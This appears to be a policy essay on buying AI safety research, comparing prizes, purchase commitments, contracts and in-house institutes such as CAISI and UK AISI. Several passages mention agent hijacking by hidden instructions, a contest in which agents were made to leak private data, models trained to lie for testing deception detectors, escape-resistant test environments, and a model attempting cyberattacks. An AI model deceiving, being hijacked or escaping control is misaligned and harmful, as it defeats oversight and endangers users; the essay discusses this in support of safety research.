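The organisers could score the entries because they had planted the flaws themselves, but the automatic checks were still imperfect. When Zhang and colleagues ran two standard patching tools on the same flaws, experts rejected 38% of one tool's patches and 46% of the other's, even though those patches had passed every automatic test. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause. The organisers also found that their semifinal rules had disadvantaged systems that were good at repairing flaws but bad at finding them, and they ran three unscored rounds before the final to catch more faults in the rules.

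DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source. It also added $1.4m, less than 5% of the original prize money, for teams that built the technology into important real-world software. Che and colleagues' reasoning suggests that a larger promise of later work might have motivated the teams for less money than some of the cash prizes did.

### Two promises to buy vaccines

Vaccines offer the best evidence on promises to buy. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5bn to an advance market commitment for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of fatal pneumonia in young children. The donors wanted 200 million doses a year for low-income countries. A company that agreed to supply a share of those doses for ten years earned the same share of the $1.5bn, which the donors paid as a bonus on its early sales. In return it could charge no more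 than $3.50 a dose (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, *Advance Market Commitments*, 2020). In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, which entitled each to $225m.

Three companies eventually supplied vaccines, which reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Coverage in the poorer countries caught up with the global rate nearly five years faster than it did for rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. This is encouraging, but a comparison of two vaccines can't show how much of the difference the commitment caused.

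The commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccines is weaker evidence that a promise to buy can produce a discovery. GSK and Pfizer were already developing their vaccines for rich countries, so the commitment mainly gave them a reason to build factories and sell cheaply to poor ones. Kremer, Levin and Snyder distinguish such "technologically close" products from distant ones, for which the commitment also has to pay for research. Most alignment tools are distant in this sense.

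The donors could also write a specification. A vaccine had to cover the strains that caused at least 60% of serious cases in the target region, including three named strains, and the World Health Organization had to approve its quality.

The US government's purchase of a new anthrax vaccine went much worse. In November 2004 the government gave VaxGen, a small Californian company, an $877.5m contract for 75 million doses and agreed to pay on delivery. VaxGen had earlier research contracts, but it had to raise the rest of the money itself. Its vaccine then proved unstable in storage, and regulators blocked the next clinical trial. VaxGen missed the deadline for starting that trial, and the government cancelled the contract in December 2006 without having received any doses.

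The government avoided paying for a failed product, but it lost two years and still had no new vaccine. GAO concluded in 2007 that officials had awarded the contract too early in the vaccine's development. Neither side knew at the start what evidence regulators would want before allowing emergency use.

The same month, a new law set up the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to support such products through development. The law also let the government pay up to half the value of a purchase contract before delivery, in milestone payments of up to 5% each. On a contract the size of VaxGen's, that would allow up to about $44m per milestone and $439m in total. Milestone payments could have given VaxGen more money to investigate the vaccine's instability and given officials more chances to notice it, though they would not themselves have made the vaccine stable.

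Paying only at the end is riskiest for small firms. Suppose a project costs £2m a year for two years and has a 50% chance of winning £10m. It earns £1m on average, so a large company that runs many such projects should take it. A small firm has to find £4m first, and half the time it loses all of it. If the work takes six months longer than planned, the extra £1m cancels the average profit, and the firm may run out of cash even though its method works. Investors could provide the money, but they find it hard to tell a good alignment idea from a bad one and will charge for the risk. UK AISI found the same problem on a smaller scale when applicants complained about a fund that paid only on completion.

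### Prizes and bounties in AI safety

The prizes offered so far in AI safety are much smaller, and they differ mainly in how organisers recognised a winner.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a contest in early 2022 on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows, even when people can't check, instead of what they would expect to hear. The centre offered up to $50,000 for a proposal. Its researchers judged each one by looking for a situation in which the method would fail. They received 197 proposals, gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and paid $1,000 each for 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. Nobody solved the problem. The organisers were pleased with the number and quality of the entries and learned some new tricks and counterexamples, but said most entries explored approaches they had already considered.

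This contest paid for promising attempts, because a prize for a full solution would probably have gone unawarded. It also needed judges who understood the problem about as well as anyone in the world. A government without such judges could not have run it, so this kind of prize does not remove the need for expert judgement.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, launched the same year, had a more measurable target. It offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The organisers could test this by running models of different sizes, though reviewers also judged how important each task was. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) reports 99 submissions. Eleven won the smallest prize, $5,000 each, and none won a larger one, so the organisers paid out $55,000 of the $250,000.

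SafeBench, a competition run by the Center for AI Safety, offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks. In April 2025, a panel of experts awarded three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. Two of the top winners were Cybench, which tests hacking ability, and AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent. Government testers were already using both, so the judges had clearly found useful work. But the researchers had published both benchmarks months earlier and might have created them without a prize.

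Bounties for attacks are easier to judge because a successful attack is visible. In 2025 the company Gray Swan and UK AISI held a contest to make AI agents break their rules, for example by leaking private data. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. A government could buy such attacks in bulk at a fixed price each. But if participants found no successful attacks, that would not prove a model safe.

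UK AISI's 2024 bounty for new evaluations was closer to a commission than a prize. UK AISI asked for proposals first, funded the chosen developers to build the evaluations, and based the final payment on the time required and the quality of the result. This reduced the risk for individual researchers, but UK AISI had to choose whom to fund before it saw the finished evaluations.

### Can anyone specify the safety tool?

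In an advance market commitment for a deception detector, a government might promise to buy 1,000 licences at £20,000 each, or £20m in total. It could require the tool to catch 95% of a model's deceptive answers and wrongly flag no more than 1% of honest ones.

To check the first number, the government needs answers that it knows are deceptive. Researchers can train a model to lie about chosen subjects and test the detector on its answers, much as DARPA planted flaws in software. But a detector that catches planted lies may miss the kind that a model develops by itself. The second number may be too loose, because it allows 10,000 false alarms a day on a service that gives a million honest answers a day. The government also has to specify which models the tool must work on, and the important ones may not exist when it signs.

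Demand is also less certain for the detector than it was for the pneumococcal vaccine. Poor countries wanted the vaccine, and donors could count the children who needed it. An AI company might refuse to install the detector or to give its developer access to the model's internal activity. The government could buy all 1,000 licences and find nobody to use them, unless it also required companies to run such a tool.

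An independent committee could decide whether a detector is good enough, so the contract would not have to fix every number years ahead. But developers would then depend on the committee's future opinion, and the more freedom it had, the less investors would lend against the promise to buy.

A promise to buy is more realistic for tools with a clear function and an obvious user. A government could commit to buying secure test environments that resist a defined set of escape attempts, or software that runs existing evaluations on each new model within a week. It could check both by trying them. Britain announced a commitment of this kind in November 2025, worth up to £100m, for AI chips, whose speed and power consumption a buyer can measure.

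## The case for doing the work inside government

A government that offers a prize for a deception detector still needs someone who can tell whether the winning detector works. Supporters of in-house work think that person must be a practising researcher, because someone who has never tried to draw a dangerous ability out of a model won't notice when a supplier has made a poor attempt. They want the government to employ a permanent team of researchers and do much of the work itself.

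They also argue that few organisations can do this work, so a government that buys it may have no real choice of supplier. The AI companies have the best models and the most experienced staff, but they could lose sales if a test finds their models dangerous. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, points out that the US government's road safety agency crashes cars itself and publishes the results. The government doesn't rely on car makers to judge how safe their cars are in a crash.

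### Making or buying

Economists treat this as a choice between making and buying. A contract works well when both sides can foresee what they will need. When they can't, each surprise leads to a negotiation, and a supplier halfway through the job has more bargaining power because replacing it would take the government months. An employer can give its staff a different task. If an AI company brings forward a release by six weeks, for example, a government team can drop what it is doing and test the model.

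This flexibility has drawbacks. The government bears the whole cost when research fails, it pays salaries even when there is little to do, and its researchers do not compete for the next order.

Suppose an outside firm charges £300,000 to test a model, while a permanent in-house team costs £2.4m a year. The team is cheaper only if the government needs more than eight tests a year. If changes to the contract typically add £100,000 to each outside test, the break-even point falls to six. A government that needs three tests a year should buy them from the firm, unless it has other uses for the team.

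One such use is judging what others deliver. In the earlier example of a programme manager deciding whether to finish a deception detector, each extra ten percentage points of accuracy raised the average gain by about £1.1m. A government running five such projects a year could therefore spend up to £5.4m a year on experts who improved its decisions by that much, even if they did no research themselves.

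Governments can also combine in-house work with contracting. A standing institute, such as UK AISI or CAISI, can run some tests itself and buy the rest. A long contract with a national laboratory gives the government access to permanent staff without creating a new agency. In the United States, a government laboratory can share staff and equipment with an outside partner through a cooperative research and development agreement, but can't give the partner money. NIST says CAISI has signed such an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit.

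A government could also place its own evaluators inside AI companies, much as US regulators station inspectors at large banks and nuclear power plants. The evaluators could examine a model during training and see how the company uses it internally, long before an outside tester receives a copy. But they would depend on the company's staff for help every day, and some would hope to work there later, so they might be reluctant to criticize it. Moving them between companies every year or two would reduce this risk, though they would know each company's systems less well.

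### Do expert buyers get better research?

Two studies of US research contracts suggest that the government's own expertise affects what it gets. *Public contracting for private innovation* (Bruce, de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2019) compared firms funded through grants with firms funded through cooperative agreements, which give an agency more control. Agencies were more likely to use cooperative agreements for early-stage projects and when the office behind the award had scientists with relevant expertise nearby. Cooperative agreements led to more patents than grants did, after the study adjusted for how agencies choose between them. The adjustment may be incomplete, because officials might keep more control over projects that already look promising.

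Decarolis, de Rassenfosse and colleagues (2021), in *Buyers' role in innovation procurement*, studied what happens to research when the buyer suddenly loses a manager. They used deaths rather than resignations, because good managers may leave offices that are already failing. They counted the patents that came from each of 1,750 contracts, mostly military, that US agencies awarded between 2006 and 2012. The data did not show who had handled which contract, so they counted deaths in the awarding office among white-collar staff aged 45 or under who earned at least $50,000. These staff were likely to be managers, and their deaths were likely to be unexpected.

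A 1% increase in the share of these managers who died in the six months before an award reduced patents per contract by 32.3%. The 1% appears to mean one percentage point, which would be a much larger increase than usual, since the share was no higher than about 0.2% in 99% of the cases in the workforce data. By the same estimate, a loss of 0.2% would reduce patents by about 8%. The average contract produced only 0.13 patents, so the exact figure also depends on how the study treats the many contracts that produced none.

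Several details suggest that the offices lost expertise, and were not simply short of staff or grieving:

- Deaths among white-collar staff in general had no clear effect on patents.
- The harm appeared in the Army and Air Force, whose project managers tend to have technical knowledge, but not in the Navy, whose contracting officers mostly don't.
- The same supplier produced fewer patents when it worked for an office that had lost a manager.
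- The effect was at least twice as large in smaller offices.

Decarolis and colleagues conclude that expertise matters most before the award, when officials decide what to buy and from whom. Deaths in the six months after an award had no clear effect on the number of patents, although citations to those patents fell. This conclusion is somewhat at odds with the study by Bruce and colleagues, which found benefits from closer control once the work had started.

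Patents are a poor measure of safety research, which often aims to produce a reliable test or a warning. More importantly, outside suppliers did the research in both studies, so the results support employing experts who can buy research well but don't show that those experts should do it themselves. A government may need a much smaller team to write a good contract than to do the work. Supporters of in-house research can reply that AI changes so quickly that people who stop testing models soon lose the ability to judge other people's tests. If so, even a government that buys most of its research needs to do some itself.

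### An American institute and a British one

CAISI receives $10m a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15m because it includes half of a two-year, $10m loan from a government technology fund. It reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff, which leaves UK AISI more money per employee for computing and outside research. Both sources' figures imply a UK AISI budget of roughly $80m to $90m. CAISI's regular budget would pay for only six AI Forge projects at the full $1.5m each.

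CAISI had still completed more than 40 evaluations with this money by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is probably enough work to justify a permanent team. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led alignment research at OpenAI, and Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington.

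UK AISI has more visible results than CAISSI. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISSI. The comparison is incomplete, because companies choose what to include and CAISSI may have reported some findings privately. But the difference is not surprising, because UK AISI's bigger team has more time to attack each model.

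Members of Congress have proposed giving CAISSI more money. The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the centre in law and raise its funding to $20m. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100m, move the centre out of NIST and have it license the private firms that audit AI models. Even with $100m, CAISSI would have no power over AI companies unless Congress also required them to act on its findings.

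### Who controls the government's researchers?

A government institute doesn't depend on AI companies for its income, but it does depend on politicians. CAISSI's experience in 2026 shows how quickly politicians can disrupt an institute's work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The White House removed the new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days |
| May | The Commerce Department took down a web page about the centre's testing agreements |
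| June | The administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models |
| July | Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left after about three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily |
| By November | Staff had received a request to report informally to a White House office |

The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to explain most of these events. His letter calls Fall's departure a resignation in one place but elsewhere cites reports that the White House forced Fall out. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press (AP) about the request to report to the White House. Critics told the AP that the centre might now change or tone down its findings to suit the technology industry.

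Some press reports overstate how far the centre has stopped publishing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying a Wall Street Journal story, described a pause in public reports while the administration implemented a new AI executive order. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Yet NIST (2026) released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 17 July. That month the centre and UK AISI also published joint findings on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, whose safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. In late November the centre released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to uplift studies.

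The restrictions seem to depend on the subject. The models NIST lists in the centre's assessments since June are all Chinese, whereas in 2024 the centre and UK AISI published a joint pre-release test of an American model. Khanna cites reports that the centre has stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship even for Chinese models, although the administration's AI Action Plan had asked it to study them.

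The government also has its own interest in the test results. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main contact in government and assigns it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. When the Commerce Department set out the centre's new role in 2025, Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". An office that defends American companies overseas will find it awkward to report that one of their models is unsafe, a problem that a university with a research grant doesn't have.

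Defenders of closer ties to the White House argue that an institute is also of no use if the White House ignores it. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in 2026, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer reports that CAISSI had little influence on these decisions, although it appears to have tested the Anthropic model at issue days before the company took it offline. Researchers who report directly to the White House may be listened to more, and perhaps get a bigger budget.

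UK AISI shows that an institute can be close to power and still do useful work. It sits inside a government department, its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. The greater danger is that a politician can dismiss the head of an institute within days or block a report without explanation. A government could reduce this danger by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the institute to publish its findings unless a named official gives a written security reason for withholding them. CAISSI has neither protection, and establishing the centre in law would not by itself provide them.

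### Contracts without competition

Supporters of in-house work say there are too few suppliers for competition to protect the government. The British government has said the same in its own contracts, though the details are less convincing than they first appear.

In August 2024 the government paid Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, £200,000 for interim and final reports on the science of AI safety. The award notice, DSIT's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), states that only Mila could supply the service "owing to technical reasons". It lists price as the sole criterion for choosing between bids, although officials had received only one. The following May, Mila won the contract for the next edition, again without competition. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) lists the new contract at £720,000 for about ten months' work.

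The government had partly created this lack of choice. It had already appointed Yoshua Bengio, Mila's founder, to chair the report, so any other organisation would have had to manage the work around another institute's best-known scientist. By the second contract, Mila also had experience that no rival could match. The two prices aren't directly comparable, because the scope may have grown. But without other bids, officials had no easy way to check whether £720,000 was reasonable. Officials could have made the second award more competitive by separating the choice of chair from recruiting experts and running the project.

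The larger example is the Centre for AI Measurement, which will develop better ways to test AI systems and help companies create testing products. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) records a contract worth £10.5m before tax with the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, from April 2026 to March 2030. Officials again cited technical reasons and a lack of reasonable alternatives. Since the government owns the laboratory, this is close to the government doing the work itself, but under a contract with a set price and end date.

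The law required DSIT to publish its intention to skip competition before it made the award. DSIT did so at 10.39am on 7 January 2026 and published the award 31 minutes later. Other organisations could still object during a waiting period of eight working days, but they had no realistic chance to show that they could do the work before officials decided.

There is a strong case for giving some of this work to a national measurement institute, because it has long experience setting standards that companies trust. The case is weaker for research on how to evaluate highly capable AI, since UK AISI's parent department had received 18 tenders for an evaluation contract only a year earlier. A government can therefore have several potential suppliers for part of a project and only one for the rest. Dividing the project would show which parts suppliers could compete for, but someone would then have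 to make the parts fit together.

Having only one supplier is not enough reason to bring work inside government. If the scarce resource is a particular scientist or laboratory, the government still has to hire that scientist or build an equivalent laboratory, and the scarcity will push up the cost. In-house work helps more when the government can train people over several years and will need them repeatedly.

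### Access to models

A government team may be able to test models that an outside contractor never sees. In May 2026 CAISSI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine models before release. Its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI have been updated and remain in force, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Companies often give the centre versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, so that evaluators can measure capabilities the safeguards would hide. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. A company might hesitate to give such a model to a small contractor with weaker security, or to one that also works for a competitor.

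But these agreements are voluntary. A company that dislikes the centre's conclusions could provide its next model later, or with less technical help. The centre therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, even though they don't pay its salaries. Only a legal right to access would remove this pressure. A government with that right could extend it to its contractors, which would weaken one of the main arguments for doing the work in-house.

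### Conflicts of interest

US procurement rules already cover three kinds of conflict of interest: a firm helps write the specification for a contract it then wants to win, has to judge its own work or a client's, or gains an unfair advantage from confidential information it learned through other government work. A company that tested models for CAISI while advising an AI developer might have to judge its own client, and could also learn secrets about the client's competitors. Officials can exclude the firm, make it keep its testing and advisory teams apart or, in some cases, accept the risk.

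Excluding suppliers shrinks an already small market. If three of the five suppliers on CAISSI's chemical and biological agreement also worked for AI companies, a strict ban would leave two. Requiring disclosure and separate teams instead would keep more suppliers available, but the government would have to check that the separation worked.

Britain requires officials to assess conflicts of interest before they publish a notice like the one for the Centre for AI Measurement. DSIT recorded that it had done so, but the notice doesn't give the result. The public can't tell whether officials found no conflicts or found some and dealt with them. DSIT could publish the result in a one-paragraph summary without revealing anything sensitive.

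When a government hires researchers directly, the conflicts of interest it has to manage belong to individuals rather than organisations. As with programme managers, the best candidates will often come from AI companies. A government can make them sell any shares they still own in those companies and keep them away from tests of their former employer's models. It shouldn't exclude everyone with industry experience, because few people would be left who know how the companies build their models. Researchers can also lose their jobs for political reasons because of where they used to work. Transformer links Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

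### The right to publish

An outside researcher can negotiate the right to publish before signing a contract. For example, the government might get 60 days to review a paper and remove details that would help an attacker, after which the researcher could release the rest. A civil servant usually needs permission to publish. This makes outside research a useful safeguard against political control, even when an in-house team could do the work more cheaply.

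Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a complete account of how to make a model design a weapon would be dangerous. The executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) supported the agency's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISSI keep publishing where possible, because open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe models. A public summary could cover which risks the evaluators tested and how serious the results were, but leave out the methods.

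### Companies as funders

AI companies also help pay for public research, including the Alignment Project. A company can benefit from such a gift without influencing any particular award. If officials worry that the company won't give again, they may avoid topics that would embarrass it, and researchers may not propose them. An outsider who looked only at the winning projects would see nothing wrong.

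A government can limit this influence by keeping donors out of decisions about topics and winners, and by asking for several years of funding upfront. It could go further and charge every large AI developer a compulsory fee. The companies would still pay for the research, but none could threaten to withdraw its money.

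## One uncertain project priced under each contract

The five approaches are easier to compare when each is used to buy the same thing. Suppose a government wants a tool that detects deception in AI models, and a working tool would be worth £40m to it. Nobody will know how hard the tool is to build until the first £1m of work is done. All figures in this example are invented.

| Difficulty | Chance | Total cost |
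|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | £2m |
| Hard | 40% | £8m |
| Impossible | 30% | £1m, if the team stops as soon as it finds out |

Assume for now that the government can check whether a finished tool works, and that suppliers care only about their average profit. A hard project is worth finishing, because another £7m buys something worth £40m. A government that finished every possible project and stopped every impossible one would gain, on average,

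0.7 × £40m − (0.3 × £2m + 0.4 × £8m + 0.3 × £1m) = £23.9m

No contract with a single team can do better than this.

### Paying only for a working tool

Under a fixed price, the government pays on delivery and a supplier that quits owes nothing. At any price below £7m, a supplier that finds the work hard will quit, because finishing would cost it another £7m. It therefore expects to collect the price only 30% of the time, and it breaks even when

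0.3 × price = 0.3 × £2m + 0.7 × £1m = £1.3m

Competition pushes bids down to this level, £4.33m. The price is low, but the government gets a tool only if the work is easy, so it gives up a 40% chance of a tool worth £40m. Its average gain is 0.3 × (£40m − £4.33m) = £10.7m.

A supplier that meant to finish the work even if it proved hard would have to bid at least £5.86m to break even, so it would lose the competition. Even if it won, it would do better by quitting once it found the work was hard.

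The government could instead offer £7m. A supplier that finds the work hard can then just cover its remaining costs, so we assume it finishes. The government gets the tool 70% of the time and gains 0.7 × £33m = £23.1m on average. The supplier makes £0.8m on average, but it loses £1m 70% of the time and makes £5m the other 30%.

A £1m penalty for failing to deliver would also solve the problem, and would let the government keep price competition. Bids would rise to about £6.29m. A supplier that found the work hard would finish it, because it would lose another £0.71m by finishing but £1m by quitting. The government would gain the full £23.9m. But a supplier that found the tool impossible to build would lose £2m, which a small nonprofit may not have.

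### Paying the costs

Now suppose the government reimburses costs up to a ceiling of £8m, with no fee, and nobody stops the work. An impossible project then costs £8m, because the team keeps trying until the money runs out. The average cost is

0.3 × £2m + 0.4 × £8m + 0.3 × £8m = £6.2m

and the government gains £28m − £6.2m = £21.8m. This is £11.1m more than it gets from the lowest fixed-price bid, even though it wastes £7m on every impossible project. The waste matters less than finishing the hard projects.

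A staged contract lets the government stop after the first £1m. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* describes venture capitalists using milestones such as prototypes to decide whether to stop funding a project. If an expert recognises every impossible project and lets the others continue, the government gains £23.9m before paying the expert. The expert's judgement is therefore worth up to £2.1m on this project.

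An expert who is too quick to stop projects can do much more damage than that. If the expert stops hard projects as well as impossible ones, the average gain falls to £10.7m, as it does with the lowest fixed-price bid, and for the same reason. Stopping an impossible project saves £7m, while stopping a hard one loses £33m. An expert who catches every impossible project but also stops more than about 16% of the hard ones leaves the government worse off than if nobody had stopped any projects.

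The same figures apply to work inside government, apart from the salaries it pays between projects. The government gains £23.9m if its researchers give up impossible projects promptly, and £21.8m if they carry on until the budget runs out.

### Two teams and a prize

The government could pay two teams to try different approaches, with an expert who stops either team if its approach proves impossible. Suppose both teams otherwise carry on to the end, and a second working tool adds nothing. Two teams cost £8.2m on average. If their approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.3² = 91%, and the government gains

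0.91 × £40m − £8.2m = £28.2m

If both approaches face the same obstacle, and so are always equally difficult, the second team adds cost but no chance of success. The gain falls to £28m − £8.2m = £19.8m, less than with one team. Hiring the second team is worthwhile only if the government thinks the chance of a shared obstacle is below about 51%.

The expert can do better by comparing the teams after the first phase and paying only the cheaper one to finish. The gain is then £31.1m with independent approaches and £22.9m with a shared obstacle. The second team now costs only £1m if it proves useless, so it is worth hiring unless the probability of a shared obstacle is about 88% or more.

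With a prize, the government doesn't need an expert to decide when to stop the work, because the teams pay for it and decide for themselves. Suppose two teams compete, the first to finish wins, and the government announces the winner only when the contest closes. A team that finds the work easy will finish before one that finds it hard. If the teams' approaches are independent, a team that finds the work hard wins if its rival finds it impossible (30%), and half the time if its rival also finds it hard (half of 40%). Its chance of winning is therefore 50%, so the prize has to be £14m for its expected winnings to cover the remaining £7m of work.

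The government gains 0.91 × (£40m − £14m) = £23.7m if the approaches are independent. If they share an obstacle, a team that finds the work hard still has a 50% chance of winning, so £14m is again just enough, and the government gains 0.7 × £26m = £18.2m. The teams do the same work as under the two staged contracts, but the government gains less because the teams keep some of the prize as profit, about £4.5m in total if the approaches are independent.

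| Contract | Chance of getting the tool | Government's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, lowest bid (£4.33m) | 30% | £10.7m |
| Fixed price of £7m | 70% | £23.1m |
| Costs paid up to £8m, nobody stops | 70% | £21.8m |
| Staged, expert stops only impossible work | 70% | £23.9m |
| Staged, expert also stops hard work | 30% | £10.7m |
| Two staged projects, independent approaches | 91% | £28.2m |
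| Two staged projects, shared obstacle | 70% | £19.8m |
| £14m prize, independent approaches | 91% | £23.7m |
| £14m prize, shared obstacle | 70% | £18.2m |

The gains from staged contracts don't subtract the cost of the expert. The type of contract matters less here than whether someone finishes the hard projects. A generous fixed price, full reimbursement and a well-run staged contract are within £2.1m of each other, while the two arrangements that abandon hard projects are more than £11m worse than any of these.

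### When to stop

Research teams often fail for a year without knowing whether the problem is impossible or they have been unlucky. They rarely learn how difficult it is from the first £1m of work. Economists usually model this with four numbers: the chance p that the problem is solvable, the rate λ at which a team succeeds if it is, the value V of success and the running cost c.

Over a short time dt, the work costs c × dt and succeeds with probability pλ × dt. It is worth continuing as long as

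pλV > c

Each failure lowers p. If p₀ is the chance at the start, then after t years without success it has fallen to

p = p₀e^(−λt) / (p₀e^(−λt) + 1 − p₀)

The funder should stop when pλV falls to c. Money already spent doesn't affect this decision, because stopping won't recover it.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a deception detector is possible, λ is 0.5 a year, success is worth £40m and the work costs £4m a year.

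| Years without success | Chance that the problem is solvable | pλV |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | £10m a year |
| 1 | 38% | £7.6m a year |
| 2 | 27% | £5.4m a year |
| 2.8 | 20% | £4m a year |

The funder should stop after about 2.8 years. By then, it has a 37.5% chance of having succeeded, and its average gain, ignoring interest, is £6.5m. If it stops without success, there is still a one in five chance that the problem is solvable. Continuing for six years would raise its chance of success to 47.5% but reduce its average gain to £3.2m.

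### Researchers who gain from delay

The stopping rule assumes that the team works as hard as it can. Bergemann and Hege (2001), in *The Financing of Innovation*, studied a researcher who can divert the money to other uses. They had mainly venture capital in mind, but point out that governments and foundations face the same problem when deciding whether to renew a grant. A laboratory could divert money without stealing it, for example by spending it on a favourite project of its own.

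A researcher who does this gets the use of the money now and can ask for more later, because nobody has learned anything that makes the original project look worse. Success ends the funding, so the researcher's share of a success has to be large enough to outweigh both gains.

Even if the researcher has only one more chance to work, the expected benefit has to repay the funder's cost and give the researcher at least as much as they could get by diverting the money. If diverted money is worth its full amount to the researcher, this requires

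pλV ≥ 2c

so funding ends when p is twice as high as it should be. In the example, it ends at p = 0.4 instead of 0.2, after about ten months of work instead of 2.8 years. The chance of success falls from 37.5% to about 17%. The funder stops early because it can no longer afford to make honest work worthwhile, although the research itself still is.

A funder might try to solve this by watching the researcher closely. Bergemann and Hege found that this has a drawback if the funder can't prove misuse of the money or commit to ending the project. A funder that sees the researcher waste a year knows the project's prospects haven't changed, so it is willing to pay for another year. Because the researcher can count on this, the funder has to release the money more and more slowly to make delay less attractive. A funder that can't see the researcher's work assumes the money went into the research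 and becomes more pessimistic when nothing comes of it. It therefore stops paying within a limited time, so the researcher gains less by delaying. But the researcher knows more about the project's prospects than this funder does, and can earn a rent from that.

The 2001 version concluded that the distant funder always does better. The published version, *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2005), finds a trade-off between distant and close funders, and that funding stops too early with either. This complicates the argument for expert programme managers, because a manager who follows the research closely will judge its prospects better but may find it harder to refuse another six months of funding.

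*Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) added differences in ability that the funder can't see. A more able researcher should sometimes stop sooner. Each year of their work is more likely to succeed, but each year of failure is stronger evidence that the problem can't be solved. With the same starting odds, value and cost as before, and one attempt a year, a researcher with a 25% chance of solving a solvable problem each year should stop after two failures, one with a 40% chance after three, and one with a 90% chance after one.

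If only the researcher's effort is hidden, the funder can still get the ideal outcome by selling the project to the researcher for an upfront payment and then paying the full value of any success. If only ability is hidden, the funder can pay for each year of work and set a different end date for each kind of researcher. When both are hidden, Halac and colleagues found that the funder should let able researchers work for the ideal time but usually stop less able ones earlier than ideal. Otherwise, able researchers could profit by taking the contract meant for less able ones, because they would be more likely to earn its rewards.

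The contracts that achieve this use bonuses for success or penalties for failure, with a deadline. The bonus for a less able researcher stays the same or rises over time, because the researcher becomes less hopeful and needs a stronger reason to continue. A book contract works similarly when the publisher pays an advance and can reclaim it if the author misses the deadline. Few academics could buy a research project from the government or pay a large penalty. If the contract can't make researchers pay, both more and less able researchers earn a rent, and the funder will usually stop both too early.

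### Deadlines and progress reports

Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, show that a funder may need a deadline even when everyone knows that the problem can be solved. Without one, a researcher could divert money for as long as they liked. If diverting a year's funding is worth φ to the researcher, and the researcher can't pay penalties, the best deadline for a project that needs one breakthrough is

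T = (1/λ) × ln((λV − c) / φ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table uses the same λ, V and c as before, but the problem is now certainly solvable.

| What diverting a year's money is worth to the researcher | Deadline | Chance of success | Funder's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4m | 2.8 years | 75% | £12.9m |
| £1m | 5.5 years | 94% | £24.5m |

If nobody could divert money, the funder would continue until the project succeeded and would gain £32m on average. In the first row, the funder instead cancels a quarter of the projects that would eventually have worked. It also has to offer the researcher a reward that starts at about £19m and falls to £8m by the deadline, because a researcher who finishes early gives up more time in which to divert money. A researcher who cares about the problem has less to gain from diverting money, so the funder can be more patient and still keep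 more of the benefit. This supports long grants for people with a strong record of working on safety for its own sake, if the funder can identify them.

Many projects need two breakthroughs, and only the researcher knows whether the first has happened. For example, a team might have to find a sign of deception in a model's internal activity before it can build a tool that detects it. With a single deadline, a team that hasn't made the first breakthrough near the end will stop trying, because it has almost no chance of making both in time. The funder would like to end the project at that point, but if it cancels every team that reports no progress, every team will report progress whether or not it has made any.

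Green and Taylor found that under the best contract, the sponsor guarantees funding up to a "soft" deadline and then asks the team whether it has made the first breakthrough.

- If the team says yes, it gets a short, fixed time to finish.
- If it says no, the funder puts it on probation and may cancel the project at any time, with a constant probability, until the team reports a breakthrough.

A team that has made no progress gains nothing by lying, because it would then face a short deadline that it probably couldn't meet. A team that has made progress wants to say so, because probation is risky. The random cancellation keeps the unsuccessful team working, whereas a fixed date would encourage it to lie or give up. Green and Taylor point out that the US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation are vague about what happens when a report is late, which has a similar effect.

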